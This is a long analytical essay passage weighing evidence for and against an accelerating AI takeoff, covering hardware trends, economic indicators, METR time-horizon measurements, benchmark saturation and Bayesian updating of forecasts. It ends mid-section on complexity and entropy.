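Until AI laboratories publish how much effort their gains took, outsiders have to judge from trends anyone can measure. Sceptics point to computer chips, inventions, science and economic growth, each of which has slowed on at least one measure. Believers point to AI's test scores, which have risen faster than almost anyone expected. Most of these figures are sound, but people often draw conclusions from them that the figures don't support.

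### Chips

The clearest plateau is in processor clock speed. In 1984 IBM's top personal computer ran at 6 megahertz, or six million ticks a second. Twenty years later Intel's Pentium 4 ran at 3,800 megahertz, more than six hundred times as fast. Twenty years after that, Intel's fastest desktop chip could reach 6,200 megahertz in short bursts, a gain of only about 60%. The parallel chips that made modern AI possible were about to arrive in 2005, but a forecaster who relied on clock speed then would have concluded that computing had little progress left.

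Moore's law has slowed much less. Intel's Poulson, a server processor from 2012, had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023, has 92 billion. The comparison is rough because the two chips do different jobs, but it implies that transistor counts doubled every two and a quarter years instead of every two. Cost is a bigger problem, because each new generation of chips lowers the price of a transistor by less than earlier generations did.

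The slowdown is visible in calculations per second per dollar, Kurzweil's preferred measure, which he estimated was doubling every year by 2001. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found a doubling time of about two and a half years. At that pace, the measure improves sixteenfold in a decade, compared with a thousandfold at Kurzweil's pace. AI developers have made larger gains by using less precise numbers, which neural networks tolerate well, but they can't do this many times. The slowdown is a problem for Kurzweil because he based his dates on this trend. It matters less to Good's argument, which doesn't require chips to improve at any particular rate.

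### How Modis's forecasts turned out

In a 2012 chapter, Modis said that trends slow down and predicted roughly where and when several of them would stop. Enough time has passed to check those predictions.

| What Modis expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Internet use had reached its ceiling at 72% of Americans, and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union | Both have passed 90% |
| In the rest of the world, it would level off at 33% within ten years | It passed 33% in about 2014 and reached about 70% in 2025 |
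| Transistors per processor would increase less than eightfold and level off by the late 2020s | They had increased about thirtyfold by 2023 |
| American economic growth would progressively slow from 2013 | It averaged about 2.4% a year from 2013 to 2024, up from 1.8% over the previous eleven years |
| Demand for computing power would dry up long before Kurzweil's figures | Demand is still rising very quickly |

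The internet forecast failed badly. Modis expected poorer countries to rise above 33% eventually, but only after about a decade of slow growth while they built infrastructure and improved education. Instead, the number of users worldwide more than doubled between 2010 and 2020. He had based the forecast on an article from 2005, two years before the iPhone came out. Cheap smartphones later let people in Africa and Asia go online without the telephone lines and computers that earlier users had needed.

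Modis's economic forecast should be judged less harshly. The years before 2013 included a severe recession, so later growth could easily exceed theirs, and it remains below the roughly 3.5% a year that the United States averaged in the second half of the twentieth century. His curve had almost reached its midpoint in 2013, which implies that the economy will never be much more than twice as large as it was that year. By 2024 it was only about 31% larger, so this limit hasn't been tested.

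The forecast about computing is also hard to refute outright because it concerns demand in the distant future, but there is no sign of it coming true yet. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $250 billion on capital investment in 2024 and $400 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres.

Modis was right that some of these trends would follow S-curves. Internet use has done so, which was inevitable because no more than 100% of people can go online. But he put the ceilings far too low, and an S-curve can prevent a singularity only if its ceiling is low.

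### Inventions and discoveries

Jonathan Huebner, a US Navy physicist, thought innovation had peaked in 1873. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he took about 7,200 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each decade by world population. He found that the world was producing about seven important innovations a year for every billion people, the same rate as in 1600. He expected the rate to fall to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

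That year has passed, but testing the forecast properly would require a newer history compiled by the same rules. Huebner's other measure, American patents per head, is easier to update. He found that it had peaked in 1915, when inventors obtained roughly 400 patents for every million people. By 2019 Americans were obtaining about 500 per million, so the decline had reversed on his own measure. Patents are a poor guide to invention, though, since companies file many of them only as protection against lawsuits.

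Dividing by population also hides growth in the total number of innovations. There were about half a billion people in 1600 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so the same rate per person means about four important innovations a year in 1600 and 45 in 2005. Huebner's result concerns how productive people are at inventing, but the world as a whole was still changing much faster in 2005 than in 1600.

More recent work on science has run into the same difficulty. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They scored each one from −1 to 1 by how later work cites it. If later papers cite a discovery but not the work it built on, it has probably replaced that work, and it scores close to 1. If they cite both, it scores close to −1. Suppose eight later papers cite a discovery without its sources, two cite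 it with them, and none cite only the sources. Then the score is

(8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

Average disruption scores fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field of science. Holst and colleagues (2024) attributed much of this decline to missing data. Databases often lack the reference lists of older papers, and a paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1, which makes old science look more disruptive than it was. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline persists after they account for the missing lists.

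Even if the average paper has become less disruptive, "Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time" found that the yearly number of highly disruptive papers had stayed about the same. The average fell because scientists published far more papers of other kinds. This fits the evidence that ideas get harder to find, and it is bad news for anyone paying for research, but it shows that the output of major discoveries has been steady.

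### Economic growth

The economist Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the great inventions of the century after 1870 changed life in ways that can happen only once, such as replacing horses with cars and connecting city houses to clean water. He measured progress by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain. In the United States, this growth averaged 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.57% from 1970 to 1994. Computers and the internet helped raise it to 1.03% for a decade, after which it fell to 0.40%.

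Like Modis, Gordon identified a real slowdown but expected it to go further than it has so far. He expected output per hour of work to grow by about 1.2% a year between 2015 and 2040. In American businesses outside farming, where it usually grows a little faster than in the whole economy, it grew by about 1.8% a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2024. That is still well below the 2.8% that Gordon found for 1920 to 1970.

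In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looked for signs that economic growth was speeding up. He considered what would happen if machines could easily replace workers. As computing became cheaper, companies would use more machines and fewer people, and a growing share of income would go to the owners of machines. Eventually a shortage of workers would no longer limit production. If machines could build a complete copy of themselves in two years without human help, the economy could double every two years, and faster as the machines improved.

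Nordhaus therefore looked for changes that should appear as an economic singularity approaches. Productivity growth should rise, but it had been falling. Capital's share of income should approach 100%, but it was rising so slowly that it would take about a century to get there. Computers and software should make up a growing share of all capital, which was also happening slowly. He concluded that an economic singularity was not near.

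The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of his tests and adds nine. One new test is the interest rate, because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save unless rates are high. The table gives the results for 1 July 2026.

| Evidence of a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
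| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software's share of software and research combined; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in total factor productivity, in output per hour and in energy use; two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains |

Six of the twelve indicators show at least mild evidence. If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, chance alone would produce two or three such results. But they are not independent, since three of the six concern computers and software in the capital stock. The lab also compares recent figures with the level of each trend in 2010, so an old trend that continues can count as evidence. Both strong indicators are trends of this kind, which were rising long before anybody used a language model at work.

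The supply-chain measure is probably the most relevant to an intelligence explosion that includes chip production. It measures the share of each dollar customers spend on electronics that goes to the owners of capital, counting every stage of production back to the raw materials. At 100%, machines could make more machines without human labour. Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that the share was flat or slightly falling, so AI had not begun to remove people from hardware production.

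### AI's time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon because ordinary test scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in practice. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how a curve is then fitted to each model's chance of success as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the curve crosses 50%. The model itself may finish such a task much sooner.

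In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new, harder tasks with easily checked answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months would imply a doubling every 4.2 months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so we shouldn't expect them to match exactly.

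METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, about as large as the usual difference between people, could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The analysis also could not rule out that METR recruited better people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and affect the doubling time as well.

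Long horizons are also hard to measure because a test needs tasks that the best models fail. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly exhausted METR's tasks. In January she had guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low. METR's figure of 27 hours suggests that her original guess was rather good, although the harder tasks make it impossible to be sure.

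The trend has sped up, as it would at the start of a runaway. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

But the doubling time may not have shrunk much during 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early in the year, already put growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. (METR's own January estimate, which used data going back to 2023, was slower, at one doubling every 131 days.) The analysis predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large part of the computing budget and companies could no longer scale it up so quickly. Growth had not slowed by November.

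A steep runaway had not happened either. If the first doubling of the year had taken 3.6 months and each later one half as long as the one before, horizons would have become infinite in August. A gentle runaway is much harder to rule out. If each doubling took 7% less time than the one before, the doubling time would have fallen only from 3.6 months to 2.9 after three doublings, which is hard to detect with so few new models to measure.

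### Tests with a top score

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5% when the test began in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

ARC-AGI-3, the latest in Chollet's series of puzzles, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim. The ARC Prize Foundation found in March 2026 that people could solve all of them, while the best models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard version.

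These gains are very large, and they show that machines can solve such problems. But they cannot show whether progress is speeding up. Suppose a model improves at a constant rate, so that its odds of solving a typical problem grow tenfold each year.

| Year | Odds of success | Score | Gain since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 100 | 1% | – |
| 2 | 1 to 10 | 9% | 8 points |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 41 points |
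| 4 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 41 points |
| 5 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 8 points |
| 6 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 1 point |

The model in this graph improves at the same rate throughout, but a believer could cite its scores as evidence of a takeoff in year three, and a sceptic could cite them as evidence of a plateau in year five. Any test with a maximum score produces an S-curve like this. Researchers also replace tests that models have mastered with new ones that models fail, so the public always sees a new set of scores rising quickly from near zero.

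*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that even without a cap, test scores alone can't show whether AI ability is growing exponentially. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, but AI ability has no comparable unit, so a test can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better. This is a fair objection to most claims about AI growth curves. It applies less to measures with natural units, such as the money AI saves or the research it completes, which is one reason to watch the economic figures even though they move slowly.

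### Better scores, ordinary productivity

AI has lagged on tasks that require judgement compared with coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Companies train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is easier when a computer can check them immediately than when it takes months to find out whether an answer was right, as with the choice of a research project.

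*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap. He used an index of benchmark scores to estimate that the best models in September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That was 133 times the roughly twelve minutes he derived from OpenAI's records of its own research, and 177 times the roughly nine minutes he derived from Google's. When he compared the same models on both measures, the gap fell to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

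Naam is right that benchmarks overstate what AI can do, but these ratios probably exaggerate by how much. METR's best measurement in November was also about 27 hours, but at 50% success. A model's horizon at 80% is always shorter, so his benchmark estimate looks too high. An 80% standard is also hard to meet when some of the tasks are impossible as given, an objection Naam addresses in his essay. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to pass. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, which suggests a horizon of a little over two hours at the easier 50% standard, or roughly a tenth of METR's figure.

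Even AI that worked perfectly could leave national productivity almost unchanged for years. Suppose it did a twentieth of the economy's work at a tenth of the cost. The same resources would then produce about 5% more, or less than half a percentage point a year if the change took a decade. Making the AI ten times cheaper again would add only another half a percent in total. The economy gains far more when AI spreads to new kinds of work than when it gets better at the work it already does.

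In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth picked up about eight years later and stayed higher for about a decade. AI could follow the same pattern, so the flat productivity figures of 2026 are compatible with a large effect in the 2030s, but also with no such effect. They are even weaker evidence about Good's loop, which could run for some time inside a few laboratories that employ a tiny fraction of the workforce.

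### A bigger budget or a better method?

In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress has recently accelerated because models now help build their successors or only because laboratories are spending more. They suspect that benchmark curves cannot distinguish these explanations. A laboratory that triples its computing power every year may improve very quickly even if its models contribute little to the next generation, and its curve could look the same as that of a laboratory whose models do most of the research.

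Budgets cannot keep growing at this rate. If the four companies' investment rose by 60% every year, as it did in 2025, it would exceed the size of today's world economy in a little over twelve years. Well before then, AI would have to earn enormous sums or the spending would have to slow. If spending slowed, any progress that depends on it would slow too. But if the models were improving their own methods fast enough, their abilities would keep accelerating even in the first years when nobody bought more chips.

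## What non-arrival would change in forecasts of transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It could arrive without a singularity, so governments and companies have to plan for it whether or not the intelligence explosion Good described ever happens. Forecasters usually spread their expectations over many years, so one year without transformative AI doesn't refute their forecasts. It should still change the probabilities they assign, by an amount that depends on what they believed beforehand.

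### What a missed date tells a forecaster

Suppose someone in 2026 gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, a 30% chance of arriving later and a 10% chance of never arriving. If 2036 ends without it, the first possibility is gone. The other two made up 40 points out of 100, so

chance of never = 10 / 40 = 25%

chance of later = 30 / 40 = 75%

"Never" and "later" are now each two and a half times as likely as before, so "later" is still three times as likely as "never". The missed date can't change that ratio, because people who expected a late arrival and people who expected none both predicted no arrival by 2036. A sceptic needs other evidence to favour "never" over "later", such as signs of a low ceiling on AI capabilities.

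The effect of the same miss varies greatly with the starting chances.

| By 2036 | Later | Never | "Later" after a miss | "Never" after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 75% | 25% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 89% | 11% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 5% | 35% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A forecaster who gave 2036 only a 10% chance learns almost nothing from the miss. One who gave it 90% has to multiply their probability of "never" by ten. The forecaster in the last row gave "never" no chance at all, so no number of missed dates could raise that probability above zero.

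Real forecasts are often closer to the cautious end. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 about when machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and 90% by 2075. If 2045 passed without such machines, someone with those views should raise the probability of "after 2075 or never" from 10% to only 20%.

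If transformative AI doesn't arrive by a forecast date, that can reduce confidence in the forecasting method much more than confidence that the technology will eventually arrive. Suppose a forecaster trusts two methods equally, one that implies a 90% chance of arrival by 2036 and another that implies 20%. Non-arrival by then has a 10% chance under the first method and an 80% chance under the second, so if it happens, the forecaster should lower the probability that the first method is right from 50% to about 11%.

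### Why forecasts bunch before the early 2030s

In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity, writes that the computing power used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, while better algorithms have made it about three times as effective each year. Together, these gains multiply "effective" computing power by about twelve a year. But sustaining them takes ever larger budgets and research staffs, which can't keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030. Todd therefore expects that AI will either become good enough by about 2030 to sustain its own progress, or slow down significantly. He puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* also forecasts that computing power and investment will grow exponentially until 2030.

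A simplified forecast shows how this concentrates the probability. Nobody knows how much more effective computing power transformative AI needs, so suppose a forecaster gives each of the next twelve tenfold increases a 7% chance of being the one that suffices and leaves the other 16% for "never". Developers currently achieve slightly more than one tenfold increase a year, and at that pace the chance of arrival between 2027 and 2030 is about 30%.

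Suppose those four years pass without transformative AI and growth falls from twelvefold to twofold a year. A tenfold increase then takes more than three years, and the remaining tenfold increases take another 25 years. The annual chance of arrival drops from about 10% in 2030 to 3% in 2031, but the probability that it never arrives rises only from 16% to 23%. Those four years would therefore spread out the forecast much more than they would suggest that transformative AI is impossible.

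Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how long such a slowdown would delay longer time horizons. In their model, a system's horizon depends on its effective training compute, and researchers find better algorithms at a pace set by the computing power they have for experiments. Horizons and computing power had both grown exponentially between 2019 and 2025, and from this they derived

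growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

where c is a constant. If growth in computing power halves, growth in horizons halves too. As a check, they compared larger and smaller models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, since models in a family share the same training methods. Horizons rose with computing power roughly as the theory predicts, though there were signs of flattening among the largest models.

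OpenAI's spending plans implied slower growth from about 2028. On those plans, Whitfill and his co-authors expected AI to complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029, as the old trend implied. For an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years. Their model assumes that adding researchers, human or artificial, doesn't speed up progress without more chips. This assumption rules out a runaway in software, so the forecast is for a world in which Good's loop fails.

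The delay may matter less than it did in 2025. Whitfill and colleagues began with horizons that doubled every seven months, and METR now finds that they double every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 would reach a working month, about 167 hours, around September 2027, before the expected slowdown in spending begins.

### An economy can change without a runaway

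The industrial revolution was slow compared with a singularity. British income per head grew by only about 1% a year in the nineteenth century, yet the country changed enormously. If AI raised a rich country's growth from 2% to 4% a year and held it there, the economy would be twice as large after 36 years as it would otherwise have been. That could well count as transformative AI, even if growth never sped up again.

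AI researchers treat the two questions as fairly separate. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In one question, the researchers rated the chance that this argument is broadly correct: if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years.

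| Rating | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Respondents were more doubtful about a sudden leap. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of first beating them at every task.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median rating of the argument was still "about even" in 2022 and 2023. Between those two surveys, the date by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier, but they became no more convinced of a runaway. These results are evidence of the researchers' opinions but not of r, which none of them had measured.

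The most aggressive recent forecast also depends less on a runaway than one might think. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, used several methods to make it. Its members think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A company would rather rely on such AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

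| Method | Date it gives | Does AI speed up progress further along the way? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 | No |
| Extend the productivity gains that researchers report | Mid-2028 | No |
| The group's own model, matched to METR's estimate of the current speed-up | February 2027 | Yes |
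| A simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027 | Yes, with a runaway in software |

Three of the five methods only extrapolate a trend, and their dates are at most about a year and a half later than those from the group's own model. If r were below 1, the superhuman researcher might still arrive roughly when forecast.

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That leaves only months between that milestone and the earlier one, so their forecast depends heavily on AI systems doing AI research and speeding up their own improvement. Todd's forecast for 2035 doesn't depend on this loop, because he projects a general "digital worker" by the early 2030s from existing trends. He thinks the loop could bring AGI sooner by squeezing three to five years of progress into less than one.

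### How well forecasters have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

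The table adds two older forecasts from Grace and colleagues' survey.

| Forecast | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems around 2054 | Median AI researcher, December 2024 | Solved in September 2026 |
| 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
| A three-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters on an expert panel | Reached in April 2026 |
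| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| No large effect on GDP or employment by now | Most forecasters, including Todd | Correct |
| AI matches the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest around 2050 | AI researchers, 2016 | Done by 2025 |
| A robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker around 2022 | AI researchers, 2016 | Not done by then |

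Forecasters have greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and software, but so far they have been roughly right about its effect on the economy. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy and society, so this record is a good reason to expect capable machines sooner, but a weaker reason to expect a transformed economy sooner by the same amount.

Most of these errors also had a common cause, an unexpected change in the trend, so they are not a dozen independent pieces of evidence that forecasters always underestimate AI. Todd wrote that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and that he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. However, Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that both groups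 had also underestimated progress on three earlier tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research, but half of those forecasters expected human-level AI by 2030, so they were not typical of forecasters in general.

Experts in the same field can disagree widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts in a 2025 survey put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. AI solved one about a year after the survey.

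The wording of a survey question can matter as much as who answers it. In the 2023 survey, researchers asked when human-level AI would reach a 50% chance typically named a year 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for its chance by particular years implied 34 years. In 2016, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task within 45 years, but of being able to do every job only after 122. They also expected their own job, AI research, to take at least 80 years to automate, which contradicts the 45-year estimate. Long-range survey dates are therefore a rough guide to researchers' mood, and planners shouldn't treat the 2023 median of 2047 as precise to within even a decade.

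The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a takeoff in 2027, their single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. At the end of 2025, a new forecasting model put the dates years later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.

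After that, the forecasts moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier, but admitted that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would correspond to that milestone.

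Revising forecasts in both directions is better practice than only postponing them. But in August even Kokotajlo, the boldest of the group, gave the superhuman researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029, and by November everyone in the group expected it in 2027. The main reason was METR's finding that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under the most aggressive version of the group's model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. The surprise is a reason both to expect faster progress and to trust the model less. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.2 times, and the group would have much less reason for its revision.

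The group's members have good records on short-range questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that three of them came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in a contest on progress in 2025. Two of the three did worst on a test of AI research skills, where they expected faster progress than occurred. That error matters because the 2027 forecast is about the same skills. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the group should become much less confident in the methods that pointed to that year, but only slightly less confident that one is possible by 2032.

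Sceptics have made fewer forecasts with dates that can be checked. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics. Marcus called this "pure fantasy" and turned out to be wrong within about fifteen months. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes a forecast that anyone can check in three years, provided people agree on what AGI is. The forecast may well be correct, but some of the reasons given for it have already held up poorly, including the claim that progress has been slow and incremental. Getting the date right for the wrong reasons would do little to show that a sceptic's next forecast will be reliable.

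Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The period he forecast ends in just over a year.

### What to watch for in the 2030s

The table gives rough dates for the signs of each kind of non-arrival, because writing the dates down now makes it harder for either side to change them later.

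| Kind of non-arrival | What would count as evidence for it |
|---|---|
| A ceiling near human ability | By the end of 2032, AI has gained almost nothing for three years on several measures without a top score, although spending and computing power kept rising |
| Steady progress without a runaway | AI does most AI research by 2030, but in 2035 its software still takes as long to double in efficiency, after allowing for extra chips |
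| A stop from outside | At some point before 2036, funding, chip supplies or permission fall first and progress slows afterwards, then recovers wherever they return |
| Slow adoption | In 2035, AI does most office work well wherever employers have fully adopted it, but few have, and rich economies still grow by about 2% a year |
| A late arrival | In 2030 and again in 2035, people still do most AI research, but AI's share keeps rising |
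| A badly defined idea | In 2036, people agree on all these figures and still argue about whether the singularity has happened |

Early signs of a permanent limit on AI progress would be easy to confuse with a pause between breakthroughs. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow future in which AI agents remain easy to distract and trick, and fixing this takes breakthroughs that come only every few years. Three years of little progress would be consistent with either that future or a permanent limit. Planners should therefore begin with decisions they can reverse, such as delaying power stations meant for new data centres. If progress remained slow into the late 2030s, they could treat AI as a mature technology and spend the money on extending the use of systems that already work.

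Steady progress would be easier to plan for, because past trends would remain a fair guide to the next ten years. Regulators could test each generation of models before the next one appeared. But many jobs could still disappear, so governments would need to retrain workers and rely less on taxing wages. If slow adoption were holding AI back, governments would do better to shorten approval procedures that protect nobody and keep the trials that catch dangerous mistakes.

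If a ban or a war halted AI development, that would not show that the danger was imaginary, and development could restart quickly. Governments should use the interval for safety research, keep their inspectors, and agree in advance on the conditions for restarting.

People might be tempted to make the same mistake if transformative AI were merely late. Suppose the forecaster who gave it 60% by 2036 had spread the 30% for "later" evenly over the following thirty years. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, the chance in any one of the next few years is about 2.5%, far below the 13% they would have given for 2036 at the start of that year. Over the next decade, the chance is still 25%. A town with a one-in-four chance of a serious flood within ten years would keep its flood defences, even if the last ten years had been dry.

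Planners can tie their decisions to measurements, which avoids the argument over how to define the singularity and whether it has arrived. For example, a government could commit to reviewing its safety rules when AI does half the research at a leading laboratory, and its tax system when wages fall below an agreed share of national income.

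## What non-arrival would say about the growth of complexity in the universe

Some writers on the singularity have made the distant future of the universe part of their case. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) divides cosmic history into six epochs, and the singularity begins the fifth. If it never arrives, the sequence stops at the fourth. Modis thinks complexity in the universe is passing its peak about now, so in his account a slowdown on Earth would be part of a slowdown across the universe.

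### Kurzweil's six epochs

Kurzweil's epochs are stages in the organisation of information, and each builds on the results of the one before. In the first, atoms formed and joined into molecules. The second began with life, and DNA recorded the results of evolutionary experiments. The third began with animals that had brains. In the fourth, people made tools and eventually computers, which improved far faster than brains had. Kurzweil estimates that the most advanced mammals gained only about a cubic inch of brain every hundred thousand years. In an interview with Big Think, he said the present is in an advanced stage of the fourth epoch.

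Kurzweil's fifth stage begins with the singularity, when people merge with their technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and rearranges matter and energy into the best possible computers. He named this stage "The Universe Wakes Up" and called it the ultimate destiny of the universe.

The sixth epoch depends on a singularity less than Kurzweil's sequence suggests. Even if people never built anything more intelligent than themselves, they could still send out self-copying machines, given enough time. At one per cent of the speed of light, such machines could cross the Milky Way in about ten million years, which is less than a thousandth of the universe's present age. On that scale, it hardly matters whether the fifth epoch starts in 2045 or a hundred thousand years later, or whether people merge with machines suddenly or gradually. Extinction or a permanent failure to travel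 between the stars would matter much more.

A singularity wouldn't be enough to fill the whole universe either. The expansion of space is accelerating, so a ship that left today at almost the speed of light could reach only about 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe. Kurzweil recognised that the speed of light was an obstacle. He thought a later civilisation would exploit any way around it, but admitted this was highly speculative.

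### Cream in coffee

Modis agrees that complexity has grown since the Big Bang but expects it to fall again. His argument starts from entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many arrangements of a system's parts would look the same from outside. In a closed system, entropy tends to rise until it reaches a maximum. Complexity differs from entropy because a very disordered system can be easy to describe. *A Simple Treatment of Complexity* (2013) places complexity between complete order and random chaos.

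*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) tested this idea on a simulated cup of coffee. The cup is a square grid that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program swaps a particle of cream with an adjacent particle of coffee.

To estimate entropy, the researchers saved the complete picture as a file and compressed it. The more disordered the picture, the larger the compressed file. To estimate complexity, they blurred the picture before compressing it, which removed random detail and left the large shapes. They replaced each cell with the average of the square around it, then sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed.

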